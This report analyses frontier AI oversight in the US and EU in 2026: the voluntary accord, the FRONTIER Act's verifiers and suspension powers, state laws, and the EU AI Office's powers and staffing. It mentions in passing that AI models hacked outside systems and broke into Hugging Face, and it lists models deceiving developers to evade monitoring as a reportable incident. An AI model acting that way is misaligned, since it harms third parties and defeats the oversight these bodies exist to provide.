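Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way, and the fourth layer addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A monitoring team can do little if executives ignore it, but it might have more success with a board committee that has to hear from it. The accord also covers more than the June order, which left out biology and chemistry.

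Unlike in banking, no public supervisor oversees the four layers. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

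A public promise can still have legal effects. If a signatory advertised outside audits it had never commissioned, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might take action against it, as it did against Workado over that company's AI detector. A case against a company that had a weak audit would be harder to argue, because the accord is only one page long, not counting signatures, and can't define a good audit very precisely.

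Trump also signed an executive order that day, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It mostly changes vocabulary. Federal agencies must write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI. The one part that could affect regulation gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the current one in statute, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other laws use the current definition, so a narrower one could reduce what they cover.

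### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the agencies and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Its members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

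Trump told the group to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in the technology and protect Americans' interests. It is also to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers. He did not announce any power over companies, and a president could not create one by himself. The group can act on a developer only through one of its members, under existing law.

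It starts from a much stronger position as a coordinator than the biotechnology committee of the 1980s did. If the Treasury and the NSA disagree about who runs a review, the vice president is present and the president can settle the matter. The president can put similar pressure on the FTC, whose leaders he can now dismiss at will. Clayton's position probably helps too, because a Director of National Intelligence mostly coordinates agencies that belong to other departments, including the NSA.

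The drawback is that the group depends on the president's support and has no statute behind it, so it could disappear as quickly as Biden's council did. A chair from the intelligence services may also make it harder for outsiders to learn what the group has decided, and the August framework is already secret. The group also has to keep AI companies competitive while making sure they act responsibly.

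Two weeks after the announcement, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton was getting mostly positive reviews in Washington and that the group was focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Of the federal powers used so far, the export control that Commerce applied to Anthropic in June is probably the strongest against a dangerous model whose developer has described it honestly.

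## What new US frontier bodies have been proposed or created by law?

Only Congress can give a federal body lasting power over frontier developers, and by early December 2026 it had not done so. Proposals for such a body differ mostly in who would examine the models: a company-funded organisation, government-licensed private verifiers, or government scientists. California and New York have passed their own laws, which the leading federal bill would largely override.

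### An industry body on FINRA's model

Several companies and officials want to copy FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates US securities brokers. Its independence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has shrunk over time. The Cato Institute's account of this history starts with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which left stock exchanges mostly to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. The Maloney Act later extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which produced FINRA's predecessor. After self-regulation repeatedly fell short, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, making many more rules and disciplinary decisions subject to its approval or review.

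Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version on July 14, 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, frontier companies would submit models to a new standards body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, it would become mandatory for releasing a model in the United States. The administration's own voluntary review has the same 30-day limit, but it covers only hacking and has no compulsory stage. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

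Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation of frontier developers. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* relied on two people who had seen the draft. The order had stalled by late August, and the accord that six companies signed in September did not create such a body.

A signed order could not have created a full equivalent of FINRA, because only a statute can oblige companies to join. The body Hassabis proposes could start as a voluntary one without Congress, but it would need a law to become compulsory. Until then, a company that disliked its results could leave and keep releasing models.

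### Five open questions and a constitutional one

The Council on Foreign Relations authors think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable, but list five questions its designers have yet to settle: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Secret findings and immature tests would be problems for any frontier regulator, but the other questions are more specific to an American body funded by industry.

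Companies would pay their own evaluators, much as bond issuers pay the credit-rating agencies that lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's public-majority board is some protection, but public members can acquire industry ties. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not want an American industry body to judge which models are safe. The American public may not trust such a body either if it tests only for what companies and security agencies fear, and ignores jobs and privacy. The most practical problem is access, because companies currently decide what outside testers may see, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements.

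The authors would put funding and access in the same multi-year agreements, which would also cover unreleased models, so that no company could quietly withdraw either. They would also certify a developer's processes and monitoring instead of a single model at one point in time. These fixes are sensible, but the proposal for independence is less complete. The authors want neutral money to fund the work of defining "safe" but name no source for it.

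Cato's main objection is constitutional. Congress generally can't give a private body coercive power without government oversight, though courts allow private bodies to help if public officials make the final decisions. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have at least as much power over its members. But if a federal agency has to review every refusal, the body loses much of the speed that justified making it private.

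This argument is stronger against a private body with a veto than against one that only tests. Cato's own alternative, which reflects this difference, would set up several "mini-FINRAs", each under an agency that already knows the field. One for cybersecurity might report to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and one for biology to the health department. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum testing standards. Public agencies would either make any decision to punish a company or block a release themselves, or review it before it took effect.

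The arrangement would suit a model built for one purpose, which could skip irrelevant tests. A general model would have to go through several bodies, and each would need its own access to it. It is unclear which agency would review a model that deceives its own developer, since that is neither a cyber nor a biological danger. Cato concedes that developers might seek out the most lenient body, as critics of the 1986 biotechnology framework feared.

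### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The most developed plan in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also covered workforce policy and sharing information about cyber threats. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

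Few of these duties were new. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the draft as turning the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that the main sections borrow heavily from California, New York and Illinois. The sections on developers' safety duties would have expired after three years.

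The sponsors turned the frontier part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
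|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a risk plan; pay for a yearly outside audit; send regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
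| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The bill therefore combines a compute threshold with the company-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. It has two weak points. A company must meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion before selling anything would stay in the lowest tier. And the responsible official may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the bill to cover capable models trained with less computation.

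The bill does better on timing. It covers a developer's internal use of a model as well as public release, so it could have applied to the unreleased model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face. Companies must report incidents such as losing control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds of incident must be reported even if no harm has happened, and that the June draft had allowed 15 days for a report.

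### Private verifiers and a public off-switch

The bill would leave most of the examining to independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Each very large developer would have to hire one and open its records, staff and systems to it. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. If the verifier thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

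Verifiers would have to decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It is odd to give this decision to a private firm, because it requires the kind of judgement about acceptable risk that Britain gave to the lay majority on its embryo authority.

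The developer would also choose its verifier and presumably pay it, which raises the credit-rating problem again. The bill has some safeguards against this: a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, it can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be unsafe, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the verification market. However, the bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Some protection may be needed to attract firms, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

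The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, and would have to consult the Under Secretary first but not follow the advice. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and would normally come after the company had a chance to fix the problem. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

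Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days before any judge considered the case, and if the order lapsed, a judge might never consider it. Forty-five days is a long time when developers release new models every few months, but it is hard to see how an emergency power could work if every order had to wait for a court.

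The same section would limit the government by making it the only authority under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one Commerce sent to Anthropic in June would be unenforceable if it was based substantially on such a risk. Officials might still justify such a letter on other grounds, such as keeping sensitive technology away from foreign governments.

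### An office in one line

The Under Secretary would write the rules, license the verifiers, keep the register and read the incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote.

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to charge large developers enough to cover the cost of running the register, but it provides no money for licensing verifiers or writing rules, so Congress would have to fund that work separately. Yet the Under Secretary would have only 180 days to issue regulations on developers' risk plans, on verifiers, and on which changes to a model count as substantial. New York's office took almost that long to hire its first full-time employee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission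 started with existing staff, but the bill transfers none.

Trahan's November 2026 revision would give Commerce an Office of AI Security with the power to order corrections. This would fill a gap, because the July bill gives no official a clear power to make a company correct a fault outside an emergency. Under that bill, the verifier recommends a change, the company explains what it will do, and the next step is a shutdown. Regulators whose only sanction is drastic tend not to use it for ordinary failings, as Britain's embryo authority found with its power over clinics' licences.

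The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is already part of Commerce, could become the core of such an office. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a future administration would need Congress's help to abolish the centre. The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) would also require Commerce to appoint a director with relevant experience within three months.

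### Testing by the Energy Department

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed that the government test AI models itself. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers whose systems cross a compute threshold would have to take part and submit models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. One stated purpose is to give Congress the data it needs for a longer-term system of oversight.

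The Energy Department is a plausible host because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has the supercomputers, secure buildings and security-cleared staff that a small office in Commerce would have to borrow or acquire. Housing the programme there would also solve the problem of companies paying their own examiners. But the department has little experience of regulating private firms, and it wants to use advanced AI in its own research, so it could face some of the old Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. The conflict would be mild if the programme mostly gathered evidence, but would grow if Congress later let the department decide which models to allow.

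In the previous Congress, a group of senators proposed putting an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, never became law.

### What the states have built

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, gave frontier AI duties to two existing state bodies and created no new regulator. The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, receives reports about frontier models. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and publish the safety plans they intend to follow. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

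The emergency office routinely handles urgent calls and alerts other agencies, so it is reasonably well suited to receiving reports of an attack in progress. It is less suited to finding what is missing from a developer's risk assessment, because its usual work includes nothing like examining a company's internal controls.

New York's RAISE Act puts its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers, including their cybersecurity. The department has experience supervising companies, though AI models are new to it. The act's main duties start on January 1, 2027, so New York has no enforcement record yet. California's enforcement has barely begun, though the state sued OpenAI in November over the July break-in.

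The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before the June draft in Congress appeared. According to DLA Piper, SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws that requires third-party audits.

| Design | Host | Funding | Strongest power over a developer | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Private body under government supervision | Industry | None at first; later, the review needed for release | Could displace it only with a statute |
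| FRONTIER Act, July version | Under Secretary in the Commerce Department | Fees for the register; otherwise whatever Congress provides | Suspension of a model for 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods | Displaces state rules on catastrophic risk |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Federal budget | Compulsory testing before release | No preemption clause |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | State budget | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
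| New York's RAISE Act | New office in the financial regulator | The department's budget | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Main duties start in January 2027 |

### Floor or ceiling?

Whether these state bodies could keep operating alongside a federal one depends on preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but Congress can choose how much states may still regulate. It can set a floor that states may exceed, as it did with the minimum wage, or a ceiling that bars states from adding their own requirements.

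The June draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office expected it to override both a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on labelling AI-made content. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling.

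The sponsors then narrowed the clause. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits and verification, or report incidents. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. These changes persuaded the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, to support the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. But the July clause has no end date, whereas the June one would have expired after three years.

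Its wording also leaves it unclear whether existing state laws are covered. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. But the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that duties already in force aren't new. On incident reports, the clause refers to any AI model, while the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. Read literally, it would prevent states from requiring reports from smaller developers that have no federal duty to report.

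The timing may matter more, because California's duties could disappear well before their federal replacements arrived. The ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their risk plans and hire auditors. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one, which could easily be 18 months after enactment. Some experts quoted by Capitol Releases want state laws to stand until the federal ones are ready, which would be an easy change. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Carson's group, ARI, still objects to preemption and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

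States would keep a role in enforcement, since their attorneys general could opt in to receive the developers' reports and sue over violations. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* presents this as one standard with both federal and state enforcement. Ting's theory suggests this is useful, because a second enforcer adds most when the first is lenient. However, a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause a state's case, so a US attorney general who wanted to protect a company could delay a strong state case by filing a weak federal one.

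The usual argument for a single standard is that developers release the same model in every state, so fifty sets of rules would add cost without much safety. This is fairly convincing for frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act requires more of the largest companies than SB 53 does. But the states would be giving up existing laws in exchange for an office defined in one line of text, with almost no money. Under SB 53's gentler approach to overlap, California's emergency office may let a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. A similar federal law could let states step back once the new office was working.

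### The end of the 119th Congress

Congress had little time left in 2026 to act on any of these bills. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as still pending in Energy and Commerce in September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had wanted the committee to debate and amend it that month. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he hoped to add rules on containing models during tests, in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

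In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of existential risks. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its election recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). By the end of the month, only a measure on AI's electricity costs seemed likely to move before the midterms, as News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reports.

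Democrats did very well in November's elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects more congressional investigations of AI companies. It advises the companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and says these must match what they tell Congress and state attorneys general. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed guardrails on AI and that her party can't wait until the 2028 election to deliver them.

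Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. New York's rules for frontier developers take effect on January 1, 2027.

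## How does the European Union divide the work?

The European Union already has a frontier regulator with binding powers, which the US Congress has so far only debated. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes one central body responsible for general-purpose models and leaves most uses of AI to national authorities. In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a product safety law that national authorities would enforce. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, a binding duty that is very rare in the mapping by Schwab and colleagues.

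The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so it covers the large American developers.

### Models in Brussels, most uses at home

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission does this through its AI Office, which is not a separate agency. The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, describes the office as a "function" of the Commission and makes a reference to one legally mean the other.

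National market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems. They check products already on sale and can order companies to fix or withdraw them.

| Body | What it does | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models, systems built by the model's own developer, and AI in the largest platforms and search engines | 75, 88–94, 101 |
| National market surveillance authorities | Supervise most other AI systems | 70, 74 |
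| Existing product authorities | Supervise AI in products they already regulate, such as medical devices | 74(3) |
| Financial supervisors | Supervise high-risk AI that banks and insurers use in financial services | 74(6) |
| Data protection authorities | Enforce privacy law everywhere; usually supervise high-risk AI in policing, border control and courts | 74(8) |
| Equality and other rights bodies | Enforce their own laws, with access to documents under the Act | 77 |
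| European Data Protection Supervisor | Supervises AI that EU institutions use | 74(9) |
| AI Board | Brings together one representative of each member state to coordinate and advise | 65, 66 |
| Scientific panel | Advises regulators and warns of risks from general-purpose models | 68, 90 |

The Act's strictest rules for AI systems cover those it classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, and others serve sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. A company that makes an AI diagnostic device deals mainly with the authority for medical devices. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, whose own safety laws will include equivalent requirements.

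Neither the AI Board nor the scientific panel can give orders to companies, but the panel has more influence over frontier models than an ordinary advisory committee. If it sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, the office has legal grounds to evaluate the model. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

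The EU also has an advisory forum of companies and civil society groups. At the forum's November meeting, the AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). So the bodies around the AI Office at least hear what it is learning about frontier AI.

### A bank's credit tool

Suppose a German bank licenses a general model from an American developer and uses it to build a tool that decides who gets a loan. Evaluating people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Because the tool serves a bank's lending business, Article 74(6) normally assigns its oversight to the financial supervisor, BaFin, instead of Germany's general AI authority. BaFin already knows the bank and can examine the tool along with the rest of the bank's lending. If an equality body suspects the tool unfairly rejects women, it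 can request the tool's documentation from BaFin, which must obtain it from the bank if necessary.

Now suppose the bank's engineers discover the model can write working attacks on payment software if someone words the request in a certain way. BaFin can make the bank isolate the tool, but it can't order the developer to change the model. The AI Office can demand documents from the developer under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

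The weak point is getting the engineers' discovery from Frankfurt to the AI Office in Brussels. Because the bank builds on the model, it has a right under Article 89 to complain to the office that the developer has broken the rules, and the office has opened a channel for such complaints. But the bank has no clear duty to use it, because the Act's reporting duties concern serious incidents, and an ability that nobody has misused probably isn't one. Article 75(3) helps BaFin get information about the model that it needs to finish its investigation, but this mostly moves information from the AI Office to BaFin.

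The answer to who supervises the tool also depends on who made it:

| Who makes the credit tool | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the tool's maker | Supervisor of the bank's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank, using another company's model | AI Office | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
| The bank, using its own general model | AI Office | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
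| The developer of the general model | AI Office | AI Office | Financial supervisor |

The last row follows from a literal reading of a 2026 amendment. Under the amendment, the AI Office doesn't supervise AI systems that financial institutions provide, but an AI company that sells banks a finished credit tool isn't a financial institution. The AI Office would then have to judge whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, though BaFin seems better qualified to do so.

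Much of this example has yet to take effect. The duties for credit tools don't begin until December 2, 2027, and tools already in use on that date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives banks a reason to launch early. In the meantime, BaFin has to rely on banking law, including EU rules on banks' technology suppliers that have applied since January 2025. The AI Office's powers over the model have applied since August 2026.

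### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The later date for credit tools comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025. The European Parliament approved them on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have started.

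*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, postpones the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It delays the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities that were already in use have until August 2030 to comply. The start of enforcement for general-purpose models remains August 2, 2026.

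The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, were late, and the national authorities were not ready in time. There is a fair case for postponement, because companies would otherwise have had to prove compliance without agreed tests, in countries where nobody was ready to check. But the people the rules should protect also have to wait, while lenders and employers are already using these systems.

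The frontier rules started on schedule, while the rules on present harms were delayed. This is some evidence that a central body is quicker to set up than 27 national systems. The comparison is imperfect, because the AI Office deals with a few dozen companies and the high-risk rules could affect many thousands.

The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's supervisory role. Under the original Act, the office could supervise an AI system if the same company had built both the system and the general model underneath. The amended Article 75 makes the office the only supervisor of such systems, including those where the system and model come from different companies in the same corporate group. The office also became the only supervisor of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and courts, as well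 as systems provided by police, border agencies and financial institutions.

A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model therefore has one supervisor in Brussels instead of 27 national ones. That should prevent contradictory demands, but it makes national authorities dependent on the AI Office. If the Irish or Spanish authority suspects that such a chatbot breaks the rules, it has to send the office a reasoned request. The office then has up to four months to decide whether to act. By the time it decides, the developer may have replaced the model.

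AI in industrial machinery will move from the AI Act to machinery safety law, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into that law by August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where duties under the Act can be reduced because another product law already gives equal protection. The Omnibus strengthened the central body for the largest AI companies and relied more on sector law for ordinary products. Both changes took some work away from the general national AI authorities.

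### Four national choices

The Act lets each country choose its own authorities, and governments have made quite different choices.

Spain created a new agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the Act was final, and it began work in 2024. Even so, the bill the Spanish government presented in March 2025 leaves credit scoring to the Bank of Spain and some biometric systems to the data protection agency.

In September 2025, Ireland named 15 competent authorities, including the central bank, the data protection commission and the medicines regulator. It also planned a national AI office, due by August 2026, to coordinate them and give them access to shared technical experts. This would be similar to the shared pool of experts that researchers have recommended for British regulators.

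Germany chose an existing regulator, the Federal Network Agency, to lead. The agency already oversaw telecommunications, energy networks, post and railways, so it had experience with technical industries, though not with hiring software or exam grading. BaFin, the financial regulator, keeps responsibility for the financial sector. The German cabinet approved the necessary bill only in February 2026.

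The Dutch data protection authority had run a unit to coordinate algorithm oversight since 2023. In November 2024, it and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure recommended that they jointly coordinate supervision, with sector regulators working in their own fields.

These models are more alike than they appear. Financial supervisors keep a role in all four countries, so the choice of model matters most for uses that no older regulator covered, such as software that screens job applicants. A new agency can hire people specifically for this work but has no existing relationship with employers. A data protection authority knows how to investigate rights complaints, while a network regulator may be better at examining technical systems. Nobody can compare their results yet, because the high-risk duties haven't taken effect.

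The 27 member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2, 2025, but most missed the deadline. The exact number depends on what counts as naming an authority, because several governments had announced one without passing the law that would give it powers. A year later, on August 3, 2026, the Commission was still saying that enforcement would depend on national authorities being "properly designated and adequately resourced".

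The delay already has practical consequences because the Act's bans and transparency rules are in force, and national authorities must enforce them against most AI systems. For example, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent began to apply on December 2, 2026. In a country with no working authority, a victim may have to rely on the police or privacy law instead.

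In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) sees fragmentation as the main reason to enforce the rules on models centrally. EU privacy law relies on national authorities, and critics have accused some of them of being inconsistent and understaffed. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone enforces the rules on models, so a developer can't pick a lenient country to supervise its model. Fragmentation could easily return for other AI systems.

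### About one official per developer

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave Parliament these figures before enforcement began, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models.

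The AI Office sent its first formal questions to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The unit has 36 people, or about one per provider. Only some of these companies make models advanced enough to carry the heavier duties, but even if the unit concentrated on ten developers, it would have fewer than four people for each. That is about a fifth of the staff that the US Federal Reserve assigned to each of its largest banks.

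Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced for its mandate and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus then extended the office's supervision to chatbots and large platforms. It also added a promise of "adequate resources" to Article 64, but the promise applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't guarantee any money.

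The Commission can borrow some of the expertise it needs. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports its work, and members of the scientific panel can carry out evaluations. In cases involving AI systems, the office can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission chooses outside testers. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other provider, during at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against capture, but it makes testers harder to find, because many of the people who can test a frontier model have recently worked for a company that makes one.

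### What the office can demand

The same implementing regulation gives evaluators unusually good access. Most outside testers elsewhere have to accept whatever access the developer offers, but the Commission can ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that the developer set in training) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so the developer can't see which tests the evaluators run and prepare the model for them.

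A developer that breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access risks a fine. The maximum for breaking the rules is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that for Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, provided the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. The US government lacked a power like this in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic. Because the European power requires a breach, it could be harder to use against a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule. Article 93 allows the Commission to require action against a serious systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has given cause for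 concern.

### The first requests

The office spent the year before August 2026 mostly talking to companies. According to a European Commission Q&A, developers already had to notify the office when they knew they were building one of the most advanced models, and it held technical discussions with them about reducing risks. Most of the relevant companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet their duties. Meta has not signed, and Christoph notes that companies that haven't signed can expect more questions.

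*Regulating AI Agents* warns that this arrangement could weaken the limits on AI agents, because developers keep a lot of discretion under the code and industry helps to write the technical standards. But detailed rules in the Act itself would probably have been out of date before enforcement began. The code's value depends on whether officials check what companies do under it.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each request was titled "Simple request for information", and that providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about systemic risk. Under the amended rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not give a misleading reply. Model providers may have less freedom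 to decline, because the Act lets the Commission fine them for ignoring a request.

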